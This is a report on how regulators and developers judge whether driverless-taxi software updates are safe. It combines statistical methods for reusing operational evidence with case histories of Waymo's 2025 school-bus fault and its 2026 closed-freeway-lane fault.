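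Frequent updates also cause difficulty, because the calculation assumes that neither the car nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues suggest that driving under an earlier release can still count if the developer shows convincingly that the new release is no less safe. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies this "no worse than" assumption to the seasons. A safe record from autumn and winter can count towards spring and summer if the assessor has good reason to believe that the new conditions are no more dangerous. The assumption can fail, as it did with Waymo's August release, when engineers changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, presumably to improve it, and the taxis became worse around school buses.

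The records also need enough detail to show whether a safety monitor failed by braking when there was no danger or by missing a real one. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that without this detail, even an analyst who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

### Who has to agree to a change

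The law in some places leaves the release of an update to the developer, and in others requires approval for at least some changes.

| Route | Who judges the change first | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US vehicle recall | The company | In force |
| California permit | The company, within limits that the DMV can tighten | Updated rules since April 2026 |
| UN Regulation 156 on software updates | The company, or an authority if the update affects the vehicle's approval | In force since January 2021 |
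| UN regulation on automated driving | An authority approves the driving system | Not yet in force |
| Change control plan for AI medical devices | The regulator, before the company makes the change | In use; current guidance dates from August 2025 |

In a US recall, a company must report and remedy a defect, but it doesn't need permission for the remedy, so the fix can come before or after the paperwork. In the school-bus case, every affected taxi had the new software by 17 November 2025, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the defect report is dated 10 December. For the construction-zone fault, the recall decision came first, on 8 June 2026. Waymo promised in its first report to NHTSA to provide an update once there was a remedy, and began installing one on 16 June. NHTSA can investigate at any point, but it often learns of a fault from outside. It told Waymo in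 its opening letter that it had begun the school-bus investigation after a media report of a single incident.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, which stopped the whole driverless service. Rules it adopted in April 2026 allow it to impose narrower limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A limit on freeway driving, like the one in California in November 2026, leaves the rest of a taxi service running. Companies must also report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, so the DMV will be able to calculate the rates of some of these events itself. A background paper for the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026)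 calls the changes the most significant since the state first allowed driverless operation in 2018.

Many other countries use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle design before the maker can sell it. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), the maker needs a certified system for managing software updates. For each update, the maker records the purpose, the functions it may affect, whether the maker sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed its tests. For a new music player, the maker only has to keep this record. If a change to automatic braking alters something the authority approved, the maker also has to apply for an extension of the approval. The maker itself assesses whether an extension is needed, so a company that underestimates an update's effects may not apply for one.

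In June 2026, the same UN body approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating the vehicles. The binding regulation on approvals is still a draft. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

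The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices get approval for changes in advance. The maker includes a predetermined change control plan in its first application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test each one, and the likely benefits and risks. The maker can then carry out the approved changes without a new application, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), also covers which changes are suitable for such a plan.

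A plan for software that finds lung tumours on scans might allow the maker to retrain it on images from new scanner models and release the new version if it still finds at least 95 percent of the tumours in a specified test. The maker would probably need a new application to have the software find broken ribs as well. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still requires a new application.

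### Delay against independence

If Waymo had needed approval for its school-bus hotfix, a 30-day review would have kept the faulty software on the road for another month. Police had issued 12 citations in about seven weeks, so at that rate they would have issued about seven more, and other violations would have gone unseen. Waymo could have avoided most of these violations by keeping its taxis away from school buses during the review, but that would have required cutting back its service.

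Companies are reluctant to suspend service. When authorities in Texas asked Waymo to do so in school districts, it refused because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo may have had good evidence for this, but it was judging its own fixes and would have lost revenue if it had decided they were insufficient.

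The August release, which introduced the fault, would also have needed prior approval. A regulator would have caught the fault only by testing the right encounter with a school bus, and Waymo's own engineers apparently failed to do that with far more data. Regulators have approved dangerous systems before. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of assessments made before operation that went badly wrong. A regulator that compares each update only with the previous one could also miss a slow loss of quality across many approved changes.

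An FDA-style plan would shorten the delay, but only for changes that somebody foresaw. A plan for driverless taxis could include retraining the flood detector on new images. It could hardly have included the school-bus repair, because the plan would have been written before anyone knew about the fault.

How much permission a change needs should therefore depend on what the change does. A company should be able to take its cars off the freeway immediately. It should also be able to release a repair for a known danger in stages, as long as it tells the regulator at the start, so that someone outside the company can examine the repair during the rollout. Prior approval is easier to justify for an expansion to a new city or to faster roads, because waiting doesn't leave a known fault in service. Waymo's internal reviews already cover such expansions as well as new releases, according to *Waymo's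 Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). An outside reviewer would probably take longer, but wouldn't lose revenue by refusing.

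## Judging from field data whether a change worked

After releasing an update, the developer needs to find out whether it worked. For a common event such as hard braking, a week of driving may be enough to tell. But serious incidents are so rare that their number can halve or double from one quarter to the next even if nothing about the cars has changed.

### How many miles it takes

Suppose a fault causes one incident per million miles on average and the fleet drives 20 million miles. The expected number of incidents is 20, but the fleet will rarely have exactly 20. If incidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of any particular count *k* when the expected number is *m*:

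*m*^*k* × e^(−*m*) / *k*!

Here *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*. For a count of zero, the formula reduces to e^(−*m*), which the earlier calculations used as the chance of seeing no events. With *m* = 20, the count will lie between 12 and 28 about 94 percent of the time.

Engineers now release a repair, and the fleet drives another 20 million miles. They should conclude that the rate has fallen only if an unrepaired fault would produce a count that low at most 5 percent of the time, which is the usual convention. The probability that an unrepaired fault would cause 12 or fewer incidents is 3.9 percent, and for 13 or fewer it is 6.6 percent, so the threshold is 12.

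If the repair halved the rate, the expected number is 10, and the count will be 12 or lower about 79 percent of the time. This probability is called the power of the test. To have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a halved rate, the fleet must drive far enough that the old rate would produce about 20 incidents. If the old rate was one incident per million miles, a fleet that covers 2 million miles a week needs ten weeks. If it was one per 100 million miles, the same fleet needs 2 billion miles, or about 19 years.

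The distance depends strongly on how much the repair achieved.

| True fall in the rate | Incidents expected at the old rate | Miles needed, one incident per million miles | Miles needed, one per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| To zero | 3 | 3 million | 300 million |
| 90% | 5 | 5 million | 500 million |
| 50% | 20 | 20 million | 2 billion |
| 20% | about 145 | 145 million | 14.5 billion |
| 10% | about 600 | 600 million | 60 billion |

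The top row is the 3/*n* rule again. Most serious incidents are too rare to provide the data that the bottom rows require, so nobody will be able to tell from crashes alone whether a modest reduction in a rare kind of crash was real.

A test may find no improvement because it was run too early. In the example, a repair passes the test after 5 million miles only if no more than one incident has occurred, and a repair that had halved the incident rate would fail 71 percent of the time.

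These figures also depend on knowing the old rate exactly. Usually the engineers have only a count from the old release, which also varies by chance. If the old release had 20 incidents in 20 million miles and the new one had 12 over the same distance, a gap at least that large in the new release's favour would occur about 11 percent of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed. To restore 80 percent power to detect a halving of the incident rate, each release needs about 36 million miles of driving.

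Developers can judge an update with far less driving by counting near misses instead of collisions. If a fleet has one collision per 100 million miles and 200 near misses for every collision, it can expect 20 near misses in 10 million miles, while 20 collisions would take 2 billion. This method works only if the update doesn't change the ratio of near misses to collisions.

The assumptions that incidents occur independently and at a constant rate are strong ones. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that software updates and changing environments can break them. If taxis get stranded only in storms, and each bad storm strands five, then 20 strandings are only four independent events. If four such storms were expected without the repair, the repair would pass a 5 percent test only if no storm stranded anyone. A repair that halved the number of storms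 that strand taxis would pass only 14 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent if the 20 expected strandings were unrelated.

### Falls that the repair did not cause

Incidents can also fall for reasons other than the fix or luck. If a fix for how a vehicle responds to school buses is released in June, violations will fall until September whether or not it works, because schools are closed. Counting violations per encounter with a school bus removes most of that effect, and comparing the same months in two years helps account for ice, rain and early darkness.

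Expansion into new cities can hide an improvement. In this invented example, the new release is safer in both cities.

| | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| **City A** | 9 incidents in 9 million miles | 4 in 5 million |
| **City B** | 4 incidents in 1 million miles | 16 in 5 million |
| **Both** | 13 incidents in 10 million miles | 20 in 10 million |

The incident rate fell by a fifth in each city, but the combined rate rose by more than half because the company moved much of its driving to the more difficult city. Analysts can correct for this by calculating how many incidents the new mileage would have produced at the old rates. That gives 5 in City A and 20 in City B. The actual total of 20 is a fifth lower than the expected 25, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

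A change in reporting can have the same effect. After a fault becomes known, a company will probably train its automated reviewer to detect it. If the reviewer used to detect half of the cases and now detects 90 percent, a real fall from 20 cases to 12 will appear in the records as a rise from 10 to about 11. The company can avoid this by running the improved reviewer over the old recordings. Comparing federal crash report counts from before and after June 2025 requires similar care, because the reporting rules changed that month.

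Running the old and new releases side by side during a staged rollout removes the effect of the season. If the company splits each city's cars between the releases at random, it also removes the effect of the city. But a scheduled release contains many changes at once, so the comparison can't show which one was responsible. And if the fault being fixed is dangerous, the company shouldn't keep the old release on the road just for comparison.

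Analysts can compare the repaired behaviour with one that the repair should not have affected. Suppose illegal passes of school buses fall by 50 percent per encounter, and violations at ordinary stop signs fall by 30 percent over the same period. Something other than the repair, perhaps a general improvement in the release, probably helped with both. If it reduced both by the same proportion, the repair itself reduced illegal passes by about 29 percent.

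Perhaps the easiest mistake is to credit a repair with a fall in incidents that would have followed an unusually bad month anyway. Suppose a fault causes 4 incidents a month on average, and the company acts when a month brings 8 or more. By chance, about one month in 20 will be that bad. The next month will again have about 4 incidents on average, so the count will fall by about half even if the repair did nothing. A company that tracks 20 such faults can expect about one of them to have a bad month at any time, so it will often have an apparent success to report. Analysts should calculate the "before" figure from the longer history, leaving out the month that prompted the repair.

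### Whether the old release's miles still count

Before-and-after tests treat a new release as if it had no record. They cannot work for very rare events, because a developer who updates every few weeks would never drive enough miles on any one release. Yet most of the software, and usually most of the driving, stays the same from one release to the next.

In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) point out that the generally recommended statistical methods treat the earlier operating record as invalid after any change. The opposite approach is to keep the whole record. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* criticises both approaches, because discarding the record wastes evidence and keeping all of it can create false confidence.

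In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it using the field record. When there have been few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone could defend a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference instead requires only a few statements that evidence can support, and reports the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with them would give.

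Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give an example in which the death rate for human drivers is 1.09 per 100 million miles. Before a self-driving car has driven on the road, the assessor is 90 percent confident that its death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. The assessor wants to be 95 percent confident that the car is no worse than human drivers.

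The worst prior consistent with the assessor's 90 percent confidence puts the other 10 percent of the probability just above the human rate, because a car only slightly too dangerous can go a long way without a death. With a far worse car, a death would probably have occurred early and settled the question of its safety. It takes 69 million death-free miles to raise the odds that the car is safe from 9 to 1 to the required 19 to 1. Kalra and Paddock's method, which uses no prior belief, requires 275 million. But an assessor who starts only 10 percent confident needs 476 million, so the saving comes entirely from the initial belief.

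Now the developer replaces this release with a new one. Let *a* be the death-free miles driven by the old release, *b* those driven by the new one, and *c* the assessor's certainty that the new release is no worse. With *h* for the human death rate per mile and *g* for a hundredth of it, the worst case comes down to three possibilities, weighted as follows:

- **Both releases meet the goal:** *G* = (*c* − 0.1) × e^(−*g*(*a* + *b*))
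- **Both are just too dangerous:** *S* = 0.1 × e^(−*h*(*a* + *b*))
- **The old release was practically perfect and the new one is just too dangerous:** *D* = (1 − *c*) × e^(−*hb*)

The confidence in the new release is *G*/(*G* + *S* + *D*). Miles driven by the old release reduce *S* but do not change *D*, because a perfect old release would have had a clean record whatever the new release is like. Only miles driven by the new release can reduce *D*.

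Zhao and colleagues give the results for 100, 99 and 80 percent certainty with *a* set to 69 million miles. The other two rows follow from the formula.

| Certainty that the new release is no worse | Further death-free miles it must drive |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 95% | about 72 million |
| 90% | about 117 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

One percent of doubt that the new release is no worse than the old one adds 19 million miles of required driving, which is more than nine weeks for a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week. If the assessor is only 95 percent certain, the new release has to drive slightly further than the old one did when it had no record. This is because the assessor started with different beliefs about the two releases. The assessor was 90 percent confident that the old release met a very demanding goal, but knows only that the new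 one is probably no worse. An assessor who could defend the same 90 percent confidence directly for the new release could ignore the old record and require 69 million miles.

Doubts also add up over a series of updates. If an assessor is 99 percent certain, for each of ten updates, that it made the system no worse, the certainty that the last release is no worse than the first may be as low as 90 percent.

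### When the improvement holds whatever the old rate was

Under the formula, at 99 percent certainty, once the old release has driven more than about 630 million miles without a death, each further death-free mile slightly lowers confidence in a new release that hasn't yet driven. Zhao and colleagues call this "too good to be true". The longer the record, the more likely it is that the old release was practically perfect, and under the worst prior, a practically perfect release is followed by one that is too dangerous.

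Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues trace the problem to what "no worse" means. An assessor might know from past projects that systems built by a stricter method are usually at least as safe as systems built by a looser one. This knowledge is little help when the looser system happens to be exceptionally safe. They use the term "unconditional improvement" for a stronger claim, that the new release is no worse with probability *c* whatever the old one's true failure rate is. If this claim holds, a longer safe record never counts against the new release.

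*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives the example of engineers who leave a safety system unchanged and add an independent monitor that can also trigger the safety action. The new system should fail dangerously only in situations where the old one would also have failed, unless the engineers made a mistake in the design or the analysis.

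Even then, before the new release has driven at all, confidence in its safety can't exceed *c*, however many miles the old one drove. A long enough record could in theory meet a 95 percent requirement by itself if *c* is 99 percent, but if *c* is 90 percent, the assessor would also need evidence from the new release's own driving. Developers also have to justify the assumption for each change, and an update that makes a taxi faster or smoother gives no reason to think that it is safer.

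*Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) combines the system's record from before the change with some prior confidence that the system has no faults. Bootstrapping relies on the same kind of belief.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, the extension published in August 2026, calculates how much old evidence counts when the season changes and the software stays the same. In its example, difficult scenarios make up 14 percent of driving in autumn and winter but 9 percent in spring and summer, so the assessor is 90 percent confident that spring and summer are no more dangerous. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in no more than one in 1,000 scenarios in spring and summer, and is 80 percent confident, for each period, that it fails in at most one in 10,000.

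In that setting, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the colder months replace about 120 new ones. With 200 new scenarios completed, the old thousand raise the confidence from 84.4 to 89.9 percent. More old scenarios would add very little, because the limit depends on the assessor's beliefs as well as the size of the record. This ratio of about eight to one is useful to someone who already has the old data, but it can't be applied to a new release. The extension leaves software updates to future work, and software changes are usually harder to judge than weather changes, for which there are statistics.

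### What a single failure does

The records considered so far contain no failures, but a single death greatly increases the mileage needed. To show a death rate below 0.41 per 100 million miles, the assessor in Zhao and colleagues' example needs about 190 million miles if there have been no deaths, but 3.9 billion if there has been one. Under the worst prior, a car that meets the goal has almost no chance of killing anyone, so a death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it.

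The type of failure can matter just as much, as Salako and Muhammad show for a safety monitor. Distinguishing needless interventions from missed dangers in the log makes no difference until the monitor fails, but can make a large difference after one failure. In one case, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions before its first failure. Restoring 95 percent confidence then takes about 10 trillion further correct decisions if the analysis accounts for the type of failure, roughly a thousand times as many as if it doesn't.

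After a monitor misses a danger, an assessor may be unable to regain confidence in it, however good its later record. This happens if the assessor's evidence leaves open that a good monitor virtually never misses a danger, because a single miss then suggests that this monitor is not a good one. An assessor who knows only the total number of failures can stay cautious by calculating the result for every possible mixture of failure types and using the lowest. These findings apply only between significant software updates, so a developer has to decide separately how much of the earlier record still counts after each update.

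### When the changed part has learned its behaviour

Reusing old evidence depends on the claim that the new release is probably no worse, which is hardest to support for learned components. A simple safety monitor, which engineers can verify by conventional means, might catch most of the learned driver's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues mention this as a possible reason to treat the failure rate as roughly constant while the learned parts change.

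Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found a counterexample. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car, saved five versions during training, and tested each in 2,400 scenarios with and without a monitor that used lidar to trigger emergency braking. The results below are for two of the versions in the scenarios with twice the usual number of vehicles.

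| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of those crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

The later version crashed 26 percent less than the earlier one without the monitor, but 18 percent more with it. The extra training had mostly removed crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, and left the ones it couldn't handle. An engineer who tested the two parts separately would have approved the change. These cars crashed every few kilometres at best, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, without estimating how common it is. Still, retraining the driver under an unchanged monitor can make the car crash more, while adding a monitor to an unchanged driver may always be an improvement.

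Researchers call a regression in a single case after retraining a negative flip. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that in image classifiers these flips sometimes affect examples that were far from the borderline. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no single warning sign predicts them across updates to language models. A clean record in one kind of street scene is therefore weaker evidence about a retrained release than about one where engineers changed a single rule.

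Small losses can also accumulate unnoticed. *ContinualDrive* (2026) tested learned driving planners, which choose the car's path, after a series of updates. With 56 scenarios, the test had an 80 percent chance of detecting a change only if it was at least 0.14 to 0.17 on a driving score from 0 to 1. On 630 scenarios, every planner in the main experiment scored lower after its last update than before its first. Yet an updated version could score clearly higher than the one just before it, in one case by 0.18. Developers should therefore compare each release with a fixed early release as well as with the previous one.

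Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems, accept that the full effect of changing a learned component may be hard to determine. They recommend regression tests and a limited first deployment. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes that developers record which version of each component every safety check used, and mark the check as out of date when that version changes. If a driverless taxi were given a new flood detector, for instance, its brake tests would remain valid, but any test of how it responds to standing water would need repeating. This is a sensible way to avoid either repeating every test or relying on all the old results, but nobody has yet tried it over several generations of a system that revises itself, and it helps less when one network does all the driving.

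None of this provides the 99 percent certainty in Zhao and colleagues' example. For a learned component, the most direct evidence would be the developer's record of updates that it judged, before release, to be no worse than the previous version. By the 3/*n* rule, the developer would need about 300 such updates without a mistake to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in a hundred of these judgements is wrong. At one release a fortnight, that would take more than eleven years. Waymo's August 2025 release would already count as a mistake.

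## Two Waymo faults followed from first incident to latest remedy

Waymo diagnosed and repaired the school-bus fault from its August 2025 release within three months, but a year later federal investigators were still examining whether the repair had worked. In 2026, its taxis drove into closed freeway lanes, and did so again after each of three sets of changes. Waymo's recall reports give dates for most of the steps, so outsiders can follow both faults in some detail.

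### How a courtesy around school buses misfired

Waymo designed its taxis to get out of the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A taxi stopped in a narrow street should move on if a bus can't get past. A school bus loading or unloading children is an exception. Its red lights flash, a stop sign swings out from its side, and Texas law, for example, requires drivers to stop and stay stopped.

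The courtesy feature caused no known problems of this kind before the August release. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, the feature and that release's new predictions of other road users together caused some waiting taxis to drive past the bus to clear the way for it or another priority vehicle.

Tests of the changed part alone could easily miss this fault. The new predictions may have been more accurate on average, and a test of whether taxis brake for a school bus would have passed, because they did brake. Engineers needed a test that kept the taxi waiting until the bus pulled in its stop arm, ideally with other vehicles queuing nearby. Either Waymo had no such test, or its version wasn't demanding enough to trigger the fault.

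Waymo's monitoring did better. On 22 September, it detected a taxi that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it while the stop arm was still out. Nobody issued a citation. In October, engineers investigated a rise in the rate of such passes, found the cause and wrote a fix. They later identified the September event as the first known case. A single pass could have had many causes, so it made sense to track the rate.

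School officials in Austin, Texas, also reported 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes one in which a taxi stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing the street. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) dates the first federal investigation to 17 October. According to CBT News, the media reports that prompted it concerned a taxi in Atlanta that passed a bus on 22 September. Waymo's first known case has the same date, so the two may be the same event, though neither account connects them.

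The hotfix of 5 to 17 November made the taxi prioritize staying still for a loading school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. The December recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

### Violations during the rollout and after it

A taxi that made an illegal pass on 10 November could have been running either the old software or the new, so counting every November violation as a failure of the hotfix is misleading.

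| Date | Violations | Relation to the hotfix |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 citations that Waymo attributes to the fault | Before or during the rollout |
| November 2025 | 5 in Austin, according to the school district | Unclear without exact dates and software versions |
| 1 December 2025 | 1 in Austin | After the rollout |
| 12 January 2026 | 1 in Austin, after a remote assistant's wrong answer | After the rollout, with a different cause |
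| 14 January 2026 | 1 in Austin, involving a bus on a special-needs route | After the rollout, cause not yet established |

The totals also differ because Austin's 19 are violations in one city, whatever their cause, while Waymo's 12 are citations it traced to one fault. Federal investigators use a wider definition than either, since the questions NHTSA sent Waymo in December 2025 also covered passing a bus that was only starting to extend its stop arm.

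Axios reported that Waymo was confident in its fixes when it announced the recall on 5 December, but the citations could hardly have justified that confidence. The 12 citations had come over 37 weekdays, about one every three days. Only about nine school days passed between the end of the rollout and the announcement, assuming that schools closed for the week of Thanksgiving. If the hotfix had done nothing, there would have been about three citations on average in that time, with about a 21 percent chance of one or none. The violation on 1 December therefore didn't prove that the hotfix had failed, but even a clean record would have been weak evidence that it had worked. Waymo may have had better evidence from simulation and from its own recordings, which include passes that no police officer saw.

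On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall's remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, somewhat fewer than the recall did, perhaps because some had left the fleet. According to Claims Journal, most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's opening document, adds that NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential.

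Even if most of the incidents came after the hotfix, it may have lowered their rate, because the two periods differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the hotfix may cover most of a school year. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the six school months after it, 60 percent would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to 5. The rate per encounter would have fallen further if the fleet had grown. Even so, halving the rate would be a poor result for a repair that was supposed to remove the fault.

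Bot Mutiny quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. If that is right, it is much better evidence than the company had in December. At the old rate, Waymo would have received nearly 30 citations in the roughly 90 school days from April to early November. The police may have become less inclined to issue citations, and each one needs a witness or a camera, but neither seems likely to explain why there were none. The statement also implies that citations continued until about March, four months after the hotfix, so later changes probably account for much of the improvement.

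### A remote assistant's wrong answer

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of an undivided road. The taxi was the first vehicle to stop, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends improvements but does not regulate. The taxi then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms.

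This incident had a different cause from the autumn violations, although it would have looked the same from the kerb. In the autumn, the software moved off because it prioritised the wrong goal. This time it waited until a human assistant gave it wrong information, which the November hotfix could not have prevented. The software still contributed, because it couldn't determine for itself whether the signals were active and then relied on a single answer. The NTSB has not explained why the assistant gave the wrong answer.

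Human error of this kind limits what better driving software can achieve. If assistants answered this question wrongly once in 500 times and the fleet asked it 1,000 times a month, two taxis a month would pass a loading bus. A second assistant would reduce the number, though by less than it might seem, because two people looking at the same poor image will often make the same mistake. It might be safer to keep the taxi waiting whenever its own cameras show any sign of a stop arm, whatever the assistant replies. A taxi would then sometimes block the road for a parked bus, but that is a fairly small drawback.

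Waymo could also have mixed recorded scenes with known answers into the assistants' work, to measure their error rate before any taxi acted on a wrong answer. If it did, either the results were reassuring or Waymo ignored them.

The NTSB's preliminary account, dated 3 March, gives no probable cause. The board is still investigating this case and similar ones in Austin, with the school district and Waymo as parties. In its query, NHTSA has so far only asked questions and has not found that the hotfix failed. Both agencies are separately investigating a January crash in which a Waymo taxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, but neither has linked it to the school-bus fault.

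Observation and diagnosis worked reasonably well in the autumn of 2025, but testing before the August release had failed. Measurement after the hotfix was also weak, at least in what Waymo made public. The bus in the January case carried cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arm. With such footage from the school district, Waymo could have checked its own count of violations every week, divided it by the number of loading buses its taxis met, and sorted the failures by software version and cause. This would have separated violations caused by the old fault from those caused by a remote assistant, and avoided arguments over what counted as "after the fix".

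### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway fault came back repeatedly, in slightly different forms.

| Taxis entering closed lanes or construction zones | Waymo's response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on 11 April and 5 on 19 April 2026, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had better information about closures | Taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes |
| 7 on 18 May, in the Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software from 16 June | Freeway service resumed from 25 June |
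| 8 from 1 October to 6 November | Updated the software on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes | Three more taxis entered closed lanes within days |
| 3 on 9 November, near Burlingame, California | Stopped freeway driving nationally and recalled the fleet | No permanent remedy by late November |

In Phoenix, the taxis drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones that the road authorities had planned. Waymo's April response suited this problem, since a taxi with information about a closed ramp can take another route. In the Bay Area, taxis drove between the cones that separated an open lane from a closed one. Information about the closure would have helped less there, because a taxi can still use the lane next to the roadworks. It has to recognise the line of cones as a barrier and stay on the open side.

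Waymo told NHTSA that in the May events its software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. The Washington Times (2026) quoted a passenger in one of the taxis, who said that it "started freaking out" near a merge. That fits the second explanation slightly better, but misreading the cones could have looked the same to a passenger.

Giving construction zones a higher priority achieves nothing if the software doesn't recognise them, and better recognition achieves little if the software recognises a zone but swerves into it to avoid a lorry. The June update covered both possibilities by improving recognition and raising the priority of construction zones. It also made taxis slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo gave remote assistants more ways to help a taxi that had entered a zone, too. A broad repair was sensible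 if the engineers weren't sure of the cause, but it meant that a recurrence wouldn't show them which part had failed.

Accounts of this recall give different dates because they refer to different steps. The Safety Board decided on the recall on 8 June. A letter from NHTSA dates Waymo's report to 12 June. The first version NHTSA published is dated 17 June and mentions no finished remedy, although Waymo had begun installing one on 16 June. Waymo described the update in the amended version of 2 July. Incident counts also differ. CBT News gives eight events in Phoenix on 19 April, but Waymo's report lists five. The report also refers to "other events" that influenced the decision in May, so the official list is incomplete.

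The last of the 3,871 vehicles received the update on 29 June. Waymo's next published count starts on 1 October, so it is unclear whether the update prevented incidents all summer or the taxis encountered fewer difficult closures.

### The recurrences of October and November

The filing for the November recall (26E086) lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the filing's description of the software update on 6 November and of the three vehicles that drove past cones into closed lanes a few days later. Rivers dates those three incidents to 9 November.

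All three taxis entered the same closure on US Route 101, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). This suggests that the software failed three times on one layout of cones, so the incidents are weak evidence of whether the update had raised or lowered the overall rate. Had they been independent, they would have suggested that the update made things worse. At the earlier rate of 0.22 incidents a day (eight in 37 days), another three days should have brought about 0.65 incidents, and the chance of three or more would have been only about 3 percent.

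Since every taxi runs much the same software, a road layout that misleads one is likely to mislead the next. When a taxi enters a closure, Waymo should therefore bar the rest of the fleet from that stretch of road within minutes. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* describes the entries near Burlingame as separate occasions, so there may have been time to keep the second and third taxis away. This might also have reduced the number of entries in Phoenix on 19 April, when there were five, and in the Bay Area on 18 May, when there were seven, if several taxis entered the same closure.

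The next day, a taxi tried to overtake police who were running a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars drive slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its path. This failure was different because there were no cones to recognise, but in both cases the taxi treated a deliberate closure as something to drive around or through.

California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. The company announced a national halt the following week and filed two recalls on 19 November. Each covers 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- or sixth-generation system. One news report gave 3,871, probably because it reused the figure from June, when the recall covered only fifth-generation vehicles that could drive on freeways without a person. It is a bad sign that the recalls now include the sixth generation, because it means newer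 hardware did not remove the weakness.

The companion recall concerned police directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a taxi had obeyed an officer's directions but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The taxi apparently did not keep waiting while the officer was out of view, which a human driver would have done. Waymo completed an update for this on 6 November, the same day as its closed-lane update.

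The hand-signal fault resembles the school-bus fault more than the freeway one, because in both the taxi responds correctly at first and then moves too soon. Waymo could have tested for this class of failure by having a taxi wait while its reason for waiting disappears from view, or while another goal gives it a reason to move. After the school-bus recall, Waymo had good reason to write such tests for police officers, level crossings and everything else that requires a driver to wait.

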